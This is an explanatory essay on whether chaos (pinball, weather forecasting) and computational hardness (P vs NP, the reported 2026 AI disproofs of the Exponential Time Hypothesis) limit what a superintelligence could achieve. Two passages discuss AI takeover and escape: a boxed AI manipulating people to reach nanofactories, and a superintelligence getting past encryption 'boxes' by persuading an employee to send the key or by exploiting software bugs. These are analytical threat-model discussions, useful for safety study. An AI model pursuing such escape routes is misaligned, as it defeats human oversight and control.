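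A more capable AI could lower d by inventing better instruments or by inferring more from the same readings. It could also correct mistakes in its model of the chaotic system, which would otherwise add errors at every step. But k is a property of the chaotic system, and reasoning alone doesn't change it. For any given measurements, the details of what happens after T can't be predicted, however capable the AI is.

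### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a case simple enough to calculate by hand. A ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. To see how errors grow, imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart:

1. Both balls hit the same disk. Because its edge is curved, they hit it at points where the edge faces slightly different directions, at least d/R apart.
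2. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. The two new paths diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. The balls travel at least a distance L to the next disk. By then they are at least 2L/R times as far apart as before, which is five times.

An error of 10^−10 m, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to 5^12 × 10^−10 m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the middle while the other misses it.

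If a player places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error grows to the same size after three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, adds fewer than nine bounces.

The calculation assumes a flat, frictionless board, perfectly round disks and bounces that lose no energy. Heninger argues that a real table is even harder to predict. The factor of five is a minimum that applies to head-on hits. If the ball strikes 60 degrees away from head-on, the factor is at least ten.

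The least secure assumption is that nobody can locate the ball more precisely than an atom's width. Heninger bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. That seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the principle alone would allow a precision of roughly 10^−17 m, ten million times finer than an atom. That extra precision would add only about ten bounces, less than doubling the horizon, and the jostling atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the disks would probably spoil the prediction sooner.

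The calculation also assumes that nobody touches the ball after launch, which matters a great deal for what chaos implies about skill.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists commonly estimate that weather forecasts have improved by about one day per decade, so a five-day forecast today is about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. Heninger and Johnson also describe the trend as linear, and guess that exponential growth in computing has been offsetting exponential growth in the problem's difficulty. That would match the pattern Thompson and colleagues found in three-day temperature forecasts.

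In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the idea of a two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early computer model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks.

Fuqing Zhang and colleagues returned to the question with much more detailed models in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran sets of forecasts on the European weather centre's model, which divides the globe into cells 9 km across, and "identical-twin" experiments on an American model with 3 km cells. In a twin experiment, researchers run the same model twice from almost identical starting states and watch how quickly the runs diverge. Since both runs use the same model, errors in the model can't cause the divergence.

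Zhang's study again found a limit of about two weeks for the mid-latitudes, where most people live. Penn State, Zhang's university, reported that reliable forecasts then reached nine to ten days and that new technology could add four or five more over the coming decades. At one day per decade, that would take 40 to 50 years. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the study's method. In *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), Zhang's co-authors described five extra days as the best case, which would require a nearly perfect model and errors in the starting conditions a tenth the size of today's.

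According to the horizon formula, better measurement always extends the forecast somewhat. A fixed limit is a stronger claim, and it requires very small errors to grow faster than large ones. Selz and Craig (2026) explain how this happens in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Tiny errors grow fastest where storm clouds form, and within six to 12 hours two almost identical simulations have completely different cloud patterns. The differences then spread to larger and larger weather systems, and reach planet-sized patterns after about two weeks.

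A made-up example shows why this makes the limit finite. Suppose errors take 7 days to spread from large storms to the whole planet, 3.5 days to spread from medium-sized systems to large storms, and half as long at each smaller scale as at the one above it. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which never exceeds 14 days, however small the scale at which the error begins.

Selz and Craig tested whether there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted by running a physics-based model, ICON, with smaller and smaller starting errors. Until the errors were about a tenth of today's, each cut of the same percentage extended the forecast by the same amount of time. Below that the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on how much forecast error they chose to tolerate, and all their simulations started from a single date in June 2021. Vonich and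 Hakim cite other twin experiments that put the limit at about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### AI weather models

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a Google DeepMind model that makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. The model beat the most accurate conventional systems of its kind on 90% of 1,380 measures. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures while using orders of magnitude less computing, and that leading forecasting centres are adopting them. AI models still have trouble with unprecedented extremes, which physics-based models predict better.

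These models show that better predictions were possible from the same observations. But most of the improvement has been in how much computing a forecast takes and how accurate it is within the existing horizon. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, Huawei's Pangu-Weather remained useful for 9.3 days, meaning that the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather stayed at or above 0.6.

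Vonich and Hakim's 2025 experiments seemed to go far beyond that. They took a past date, ran GraphCast from the best available reconstruction of that day's weather, and compared the forecast with what had happened. They then calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, made a small change in that direction, and ran the forecast again. After many repetitions, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued.

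They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. They extended the process to 32 days for 61 of the starting times. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5, and stayed useful for 27.5 days.

This method can't forecast the weather, because it uses the future weather to find the starting state. Vonich and Hakim present it as a proof that a model can follow the real weather for a month from some starting state. They argue that the atmosphere is therefore probably at least that predictable on large scales.

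However, Vonich and Hakim's changes to the starting state may have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting errors in the recorded weather. Because a slight change at the start can greatly alter a chaotic system's forecast several weeks later, anyone who already knows the outcome can use small changes to move the forecast toward it. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its squared error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of that gap may be because Pangu-Weather accepts only some of the adjusted data.

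In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each case. This removed 76% of the error over ten days, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state, so a good fit doesn't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. When they accepted changes to the starting state only if both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather improved, the benefit to GraphCast from the new starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. They now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't tell where a meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

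### Models without a butterfly effect

Another reason for doubt is that AI models may not reproduce the way real errors grow. Selz and Craig gave six of them starting errors a thousandth the size of today's. In some models, the errors showed no fast early growth, as if better measurement could extend forecasts forever. In others, they grew fast early on, but this growth came from numerical noise, and in two models it disappeared on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales, but that the models captured the rapid growth of very small errors poorly.

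Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather has one version that forecasts in 24-hour steps and another that forecasts in one-hour steps. The 24-hour version has no butterfly effect. The one-hour version shows something like it, but its forecasts are useful for only two days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The researchers suggest that a model trained on coarser data learns the average effect of small processes on large ones without the rapidly growing errors that small processes produce.

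A model without a butterfly effect can therefore forecast better and still give a poor estimate of the ultimate limit. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts, because today's starting errors are too large for it to matter. Vonich and Hakim reasonably answer part of the criticism by noting that their forecasts matched real weather and not just another run of the same model. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. But since their follow-up weakens the month-long result, the physics-based estimates of roughly two weeks are still the better evidence. Nobody can test those estimates directly until starting errors are much smaller.

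### From chaos to a low skill ceiling

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform people in almost every domain. They imagine a system with unlimited intelligence and computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. It couldn't measure anything perfectly, so it would have a prediction horizon too. Choosing a good action often requires predicting its consequences. Where those consequences are chaotic, the skill ceiling is low and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

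They accept that many tasks leave ample room for improvement and that chaos doesn't make intelligence useless. The averages may be predictable even when the details aren't, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems the averages change unpredictably, or depend on exactly how the system started.

How much chaos limits prediction depends on the system's time scale. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. This is probably at least 100,000 years for the slow churning of the Earth's mantle and typically less than a second for chaos in networks of neurons. If the starting error is a millionth of what a user can tolerate, predictions stay useful for about 14 Lyapunov times, which is probably at least 1.4 million years for the mantle and typically less than 14 seconds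 for the neurons. So knowing that a system is chaotic is little help in judging whether people or AI systems can plan around it.

AI Impacts concludes that even the best physically possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original wherever the brain is chaotic. If so, an AI system couldn't work out what someone will say next week by simulating every neuron. But people predict each other's behaviour every day without simulating neurons, and AI Impacts accepts that much of what brains do is either not chaotic or predictable on average.

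### Planning around chaos

The weakest step in the argument is from prediction to skill, because people often succeed at tasks whose details they can't predict. Heninger's own example is professional pinball players, who do well mainly by keeping the ball away from the disks. They catch it with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it safely. A builder, too, can put up a roof that will survive the next storm without knowing when the storm will come. A more capable planner might find more plans like these, but they wouldn't help someone betting on rain on a particular day next spring.

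A planner can also watch what happens and make corrections. Suppose a machine could measure the pinball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to only half a millimetre before the next correction, so the machine could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely while predicting only one bounce at a time instead of 12. Its success would depend on the speed and accuracy of its sensors and controls, and even a brilliant planner would gain nothing from this approach without them.

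Forecasters can often predict averages further ahead than single events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given afternoon next March, but a water company can plan reservoirs from the usual rainfall for the month. Averaging many forecasts of the same weather also helps, because their random errors partly cancel out. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that this extends useful skill to about 23 days. Averaging loses detail, however, and works less well when the averages themselves are changing.

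Sensitivity to small changes could also make a chaotic system easier to steer. If an atom-sized error moves the pinball by 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, an atom-sized push does too. But aiming that push requires knowing the ball's path to the same precision, so a single push can't steer the ball further ahead than the planner can predict. Steering for longer takes repeated measurements and pushes. AI Impacts gives the example of weather control by cloud seeding, which would require adjusting the inputs every day. Other people may also notice the pushes and counteract them.

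Some interventions change the system itself. A freely swinging double pendulum is a textbook example of chaos, but a fast enough vibration can hold it upright. The vibration changes k in the formula, which passive observation cannot do.

The last reply is that an AI system competing with people doesn't need to predict the weather a year ahead if they can't either. Chaos does narrow its lead. If errors double daily, a thousandfold advantage in precision extends its forecasts by only about ten days. But a short lead can still be valuable. An electricity trader who knows about a drop in wind one day before everyone else can buy power while it is still cheap.

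Critics also point out that the argument, stated loosely, would apply to people too. If chaos is common and planning requires prediction, people shouldn't be able to achieve much, yet they have landed on the Moon and live through winters in Antarctica. They did this by finding predictable parts of the world and building on them. The important question for superintelligence is how many such parts people have not yet found. Nobody can answer it with chaos theory, and anyone who thinks few remain has to explain why scientists and engineers keep finding more.

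This reply is convincing against the claim that chaos makes superintelligence weak in general. It doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some skills have low ceilings, and AI Impacts itself says that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

### Which abilities chaos limits

The effect of chaos on a task depends mainly on how far ahead the task requires detailed predictions and whether anyone can make corrections along the way.

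| Task | Effect of chaos |
|---|---|
| Predicting a town's weather on a date three months away | Little improvement possible over the historical average |
| Predicting tomorrow's weather | Room to improve, through better models and measurements |
| Planning for a typical winter | Small, unless the averages are changing unpredictably |
| Guiding a chaotic system with frequent corrections | Depends on the speed and precision of sensors and controls |
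| Proving a theorem or choosing a chess move | None |

AI Impacts describes a story sometimes told about superintelligence, in which an AI system confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and ends with the AI system in control of deadly nanofactories. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless, because the system would have to predict every step in detail and couldn't correct any of them. Chaos is a much weaker obstacle to a system that hires contractors, checks their work and replaces any who fail. Societies may be chaotic too, and some people therefore expect little from superhuman leaders, but leaders can also change course when a policy goes wrong.

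## What does computational hardness rule out?

A van driver who has to visit 60 addresses and return to the first has about 7 × 10^79 routes to choose from, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. The distances are known and involve neither chance nor chaos, so a perfect reasoner would find the shortest route. No computer could check every route, but free software finds the shortest one in about a second, and proves it is the shortest, by ruling out enormous groups of routes at once.

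A problem is computationally hard if the number of steps needed to solve it grows very fast with its size, whatever method is used. It is easy to show that checking every possible solution takes too long, but a superintelligence might use another method. To show that no intelligence could do better, we have to rule out all faster methods, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

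Computer scientists judge a method by how its number of steps grows with n, the size of the problem. If that number grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the method is polynomial. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial method can answer, such as whether a number appears in a list.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence might take far longer. "Is there a round trip shorter than 500 km?" belongs to NP, because anyone given such a route can add up the distances. Every question in P is also in NP.

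The standard example of a hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. For example, a host might be choosing guests from a list of n people, with conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Cleo". Each condition, or clause, offers three options, and at least one must be met. The problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every clause. Each person is a variable with two possible values, in or out, so there are 2^n guest lists. With 100 people that is about 10^30 lists, although checking any one of them is quick.

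In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that a computer can translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem without making it more than polynomially larger. A problem in NP is called NP-complete if every problem in NP can be translated into it this way. Examples include 3-SAT and the yes-or-no versions of the delivery problem (known as the travelling-salesman problem) and of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give a polynomial-time method for everything in NP, and P would equal NP.

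### Proven limits and conjectured ones

Some problems are beyond every method. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians call such problems undecidable. The proof is short:

1. Assume that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite. It runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever".
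3. Give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong and can't exist.

This argument doesn't depend on how clever H is, so it holds for a superintelligence too. But it rules out only a single method that is right about every program. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and a better reasoner could do this for more programs.

Mathematicians have also proved that for some problems computers can solve, the number of steps required grows very quickly with the size of the problem. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that for chess on an n × n board, the number of steps needed to work out who wins with perfect play grows faster than any fixed power of n. The theorem sets no limit for the ordinary board, because its size is fixed, and chess programs beat even the best human players without having solved the game.

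Nearly all experts believe that P is not equal to NP, but nobody has proved it, and existing results fall far short of a proof. A problem's difficulty can be measured by the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that solves it. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the lower bounds previously proved for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to the size of the input. An OpenAI preprint of 24 November 2026 appears to contain a slightly higher bound for checking whether a list has duplicates. Specialists have not confirmed it, and even if it is correct, it is far below the growth that most of them expect for 3-SAT.

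### What a million times more computing buys

A computer that ran a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run 2^100 steps. The table compares the largest problem it could solve in that time with the largest that a computer a million times faster could solve in the same time.

| Steps grow as | Largest n with 2^100 steps | Largest n with a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
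| 2^n | 100 | 120 |
| 1.31^n | 257 | 308 |
| 2^√n | 10,000 | 14,400 |
| n² | about 10^15 | about 10^18 |

If a problem with n variables takes b^n steps to solve, a million times more computing adds ln(1,000,000) / ln(b) variables to the largest problem a computer can handle, whatever the previous limit was. That is about 20 more variables for 2^n steps and about 51 for 1.31^n. For 2^√n steps, a limit of 10,000 variables rises to about 14,400. For n² steps, the limit becomes a thousand times larger.

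Trying every combination in 3-SAT takes about 2^n steps, and the best guarantee researchers had before October 2026 was roughly 1.31^n. The 2^√n case is only an illustration, since nobody has announced a method for 3-SAT that grows so slowly.

A better method can help much more than a faster machine. Switching from a method that takes 2^n steps to one that takes 1.31^n takes the original computer from 100 variables to 257. Trying every combination of 257 variables would require 2^157 times as much computing as for 100. Any large gains superintelligence brings on exponentially hard problems will have to come mainly from better methods.

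### The argument that hardness caps any intelligence

In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who worked on starting Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, argues that computational hardness limits what any AI system can do. He complains that "intelligence", unlike hardness, has no technical meaning from which anyone could derive what a superintelligence can and cannot do. Hardness is a property of the problem, so it constrains every solver on any machine we know how to design. Hard problems surround people's goals, and they would surround an AI system's goals too. Adams considers hardness results good news for safety because people could use hard problems to build boxes that no intelligence can escape. He admits that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, but compares the possibility that P = NP to a pinhole.

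Adams overstates the contrast a little, because the Legg-Hutter score formally defines intelligence, even though nobody can calculate it. But his argument doesn't need intelligence to be undefined, since a proven bound on every method would apply to a superintelligence under any definition.

The technologist Ramez Naam has applied similar reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he argues, a system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (presumably √2/2). In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that such a system could copy itself and get a successor just as intelligent.

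### Testing the replies

Gwern breaks the argument from hardness into a chain of premises and rejects most of them. He first disputes that the problems an agent meets are as hard as the theorems suggest. NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every instance of 3-SAT, but a method could still be fast on nearly all the instances anyone cares about.

Solvers' results support him. Programs have found provably shortest tours for up to 85,900 cities. In 2012 Jussi Rintanen reported that his planner had solved a satellite-scheduling problem with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation into clauses. For that problem, a guarantee of 1.31^n steps would allow a number of steps more than two million digits long. The planner never had to undo a guess. Formulas from real planning tasks have a lot of structure,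 so one decision often settles many others.

Hard cases can be ordinary, though. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.3 clauses per variable have hardly any structure to exploit, and those with only a few hundred variables can be too hard for the best solvers. Other formulas are hard only for one type of method. Most solvers rely on a form of reasoning called resolution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes, which is obvious to anyone who can count. Getting past such formulas takes a new idea, and a superintelligence should be good at producing new ideas.

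Gwern's next reply is that an approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, or less than half a kilometre per 1,000 km. This shows that hardness doesn't make route planning hopeless, but it also means that a superintelligence could shorten that tour by no more than 0.0474%. Software written by people has already brought the task close to its skill ceiling.

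Approximation doesn't always work this well. If each clause names three different people, a host who tosses a coin to decide whether to invite each guest satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even when some guest list satisfies every clause.

Algorithms also improve, but very unevenly. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For moderately large problems, 30% to 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

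A family of algorithms that has stopped improving may have reached its limit, or it may improve again when someone has a new idea. Sorting a list by comparing pairs of items has reached its limit. Mathematicians have proved that no such method can have a running time that grows more slowly than that of the best methods from the 1940s. For most other families, nobody knows whether improvement is still possible. The study compares theoretical growth rates, so it misses many of the practical tricks that make SAT solvers fast.

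Sometimes people can avoid the hard problem. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that drives worse than a person. The owner can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location.

His remaining replies concern competition. People face the same hard problems, and as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks in a passage that Gwern quotes, machines wouldn't have to solve every NP problem to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than ours. Small advantages can also matter a great deal. A shipping company with a profit margin of only a few percent would gain a lot by removing the last one or two percent of waste from its routes. These points show that hardness doesn't prevent an AI system from outperforming people, but they don't establish by how much. On the problems where hardness does limit performance, the lead in problem size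 may be as small as the first rows of the table suggest.

### Hardness chosen on purpose

Gwern's replies are weakest in the case of encryption, because its designers look for a problem that is hard for an attacker and make sure the attacker has to solve it.

Hard cases are the norm in cryptography, because users pick keys at random and designers choose schemes in which practically every key is hard to find. An approximate answer is usually useless too. In a good cipher, a guess with 120 of the 128 bits right produces gibberish, just as a random guess would, so the attacker can't tell that she is close.

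More computing doesn't help much either. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 11 trillion years, and a machine a million times faster would still need about 11 million years. The user can cancel that millionfold advantage by adding 20 bits to the key, which requires almost no extra computing.

A better algorithm would threaten the ciphers in everyday use, none of which has been proved secure. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, since it would only show that some cases are hard. Shor's algorithm would let a sufficiently large quantum computer factor the numbers that protect much of today's internet traffic. AI systems are also looking for weaknesses. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos devised an attack on a simplified version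 of AES, the most widely used cipher. The simplification matters because researchers routinely break weakened ciphers long before the full versions, if they break those at all.

An attacker can also obtain secrets without breaking a strong cipher. Gwern uses the documents that Edward Snowden leaked to list ways the US National Security Agency did this. It intercepted computers in the post and added hardware bugs, tapped private cables, stole keys and exploited software flaws. He concludes that the hardness of factoring is often one of the least important parts of a system's security.

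The same goes for the boxes Adams imagines. Encryption could stop a superintelligence from reading a file for which it has no key, but not from persuading an employee to send the key or finding a bug in the program that stores it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers have used ETH to derive limits for many other problems. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports an estimate by Anthropic that more than 800 papers rely on ETH.

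ETH only excludes methods whose exponent shrinks toward zero as a fraction of n, the number of variables, as n grows. A method that takes 1.31^n steps is consistent with ETH because 1.31^n is the same as 2^(0.39n), and the exponent stays at 0.39 of n. For 100 variables, that method needs about 5 × 10^11 steps, compared with 10^30 for trying every combination. ETH is therefore weaker than the claim news reports often describe, that computers can do little better than try every answer.

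On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found such a method, and Anthropic published a separate disproof within hours. Both companies date the discovery to 16 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't rely on randomness and counts all the solutions of a formula, which is harder than telling whether there is one. OpenAI's algorithm does the same for clauses of any fixed length. For 3-SAT, both companies claim a running time of

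2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so if the proofs are right, ETH is false. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536, 3/4 when n is 2^64, and 1/2 when n is 2^256, or about 10^77.

### Why the new algorithms are useless in practice

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with the help of Claude models, explains where this slow progress comes from. Anthropic's algorithm spreads the formula over K tables. Each pair of tables shares a string of bits on which the two must agree, and summing over all possible strings gives the number of solutions. Computing this sum directly takes about 2^S steps, where S is the total number of shared bits.

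The algorithm rewrites the tests for agreement as a sum of positive and negative terms, each quick to calculate in its own order. It then merges the tables into groups and repeats the process. Each further round squares the number of tables, K, and divides the exponent by √2. Halving the exponent therefore takes two more rounds, which raise K to the fourth power. After t rounds, K is about 2^(2^t) and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of √(log K), which is where the √(log n) in the running time comes from.

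The hidden constant makes things much worse. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's proven bound beats the best older methods on general 3-SAT only beyond 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, a number with more than 600 billion digits. His tighter analysis lowers this to a number with 2.6 billion digits. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, gives about 10^2,389 variables for OpenAI's algorithm. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write down a formula of any of these sizes.

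### What the checks cover

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against basic rules of logic. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a single bug is unlikely to let a false proof through.

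A kernel can't determine whether the statement it has checked is the one people care about. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has proposed for any machine-checked proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

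For ETH, the machine checking looks good. Alkan reports that volunteers have run both proofs through independent checkers. Neither company had formalised the step from its own model of a computer to a standard one, but outside researchers did so between 2 and 5 November. OpenAI's Lean proof is for a slightly weaker running time than its paper claims, but this would still be enough to refute ETH.

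Impagliazzo, Paturi and MIT's Ryan Williams, who has long doubted the hypothesis, are organising the human review. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they have warned people not to treat their participation as certification. They had announced no verdict by 7 November. According to Alkan, they still had to decide whether the Lean definitions capture ETH as researchers normally state it and to check the argument for the faster running time in OpenAI's paper.

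Some other researchers did not wait for the official review. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it was safe to assume ETH was finished, although he had not verified the proof himself. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs, which is good evidence that people can follow the main idea and need not just trust a machine's approval of it. Among papers from November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still calls the disproofs claims. The disproofs are probably correct, but the official review was unfinished.

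### What would and wouldn't follow

A disproof of ETH would not show that P equals NP. Showing that would take a polynomial-time algorithm, and the new running times are much closer to 2^n than to any fixed power of n.

It wouldn't give faster methods for every hard problem either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* names Vertex Cover and Independent Set among the problems that would benefit. (Independent Set asks for a large group of people of whom no two know each other.) But Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that the travelling-salesman problem gains nothing, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. To see why this matters, take a translation that turns a problem of size n into a formula with n × log n variables. The new exponent is then roughly

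(n × log n) × log log n / √(log n) = n × √(log n) × log log n

which is larger than n, so the detour through 3-SAT is slower than a method that takes 2^n steps.

Geekweek warns that the discovery could eventually threaten encryption. There is no sign of this so far. Williams asked OpenAI about it early on, and Tamindir reports that the company had checked and was reasonably sure that the discovery doesn't break any encryption. A cipher written as a 3-SAT formula would have many thousands of variables, but according to calculations that Majdoddin cites, the main algorithm in OpenAI's paper amounts to trying every combination unless the number of variables has more than three billion digits.

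The limits that researchers derived from ETH may mostly survive in a weaker form. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Brunner and colleagues are more optimistic and propose returning to an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which excludes only methods whose exponent grows as a power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. For finding the shortest tour between points on a flat map, ETH excluded every exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the older hypothesis still excludes n^0.49.

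| Conjecture | What it excludes for satisfiability problems | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | steps that grow as a fixed power of n | unproven, widely believed |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | an exponent that grows as a power of n below 1 | unproven, consistent with the new algorithms |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | an exponent that becomes a vanishing fraction of n | reported false, under review |
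| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | a single base below 2 that works for every clause length | false if ETH is false |

If the review confirms the proofs, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which hundreds of papers relied on, is false. Anyone who listed solving 3-SAT in less than exponential time among the things no superintelligence could do would have been wrong, and AI systems would have discovered the error. This should make us more careful about other limits that rest on conjecture, including P ≠ NP, although P ≠ NP rules out far less than ETH does and far more people have tried to refute it. The undecidability of the halting problem is unaffected, because Turing proved it.

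AI systems may also confirm limits. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that on 6 November the company Physical Superintelligence announced that its system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on problems without special structure, at least when speed is measured by how often a computer has to consult its input. That proof also came with a Lean check and had not yet been peer reviewed. If the proof is right, a more capable AI system has established a limit that was previously only suspected.

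## Do problems that defeated human experts give way as ability rises?

In 1962 Erdős and Sós conjectured that every network with enough links contains every tree (a branching network without loops) of a given size. Mathematicians proved many special cases, but the whole conjecture remained unproved until OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved it in 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Until then, nobody could have known whether proving the conjecture required only a new idea or was beyond every possible solver.

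### Missing ideas and real barriers

Greater ability can help only if there is a proof to find. Some statements are independent of the axioms, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor disprove them, so no amount of intelligence will settle them from those axioms.

Other statements may have proofs that are too long for anyone to write. No computable formula can give an upper limit on the length of every provable statement's shortest proof. If one could, a program could decide whether any given statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit, and mathematicians have shown that no program can do this.

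Decades of failure look similar in all these cases. Mathematics is still the best place to study the question, because a computer can check a finished proof and its correctness doesn't depend on chance, rivals or missing data.

### From 5% to 98% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of very difficult math problems with unpublished answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

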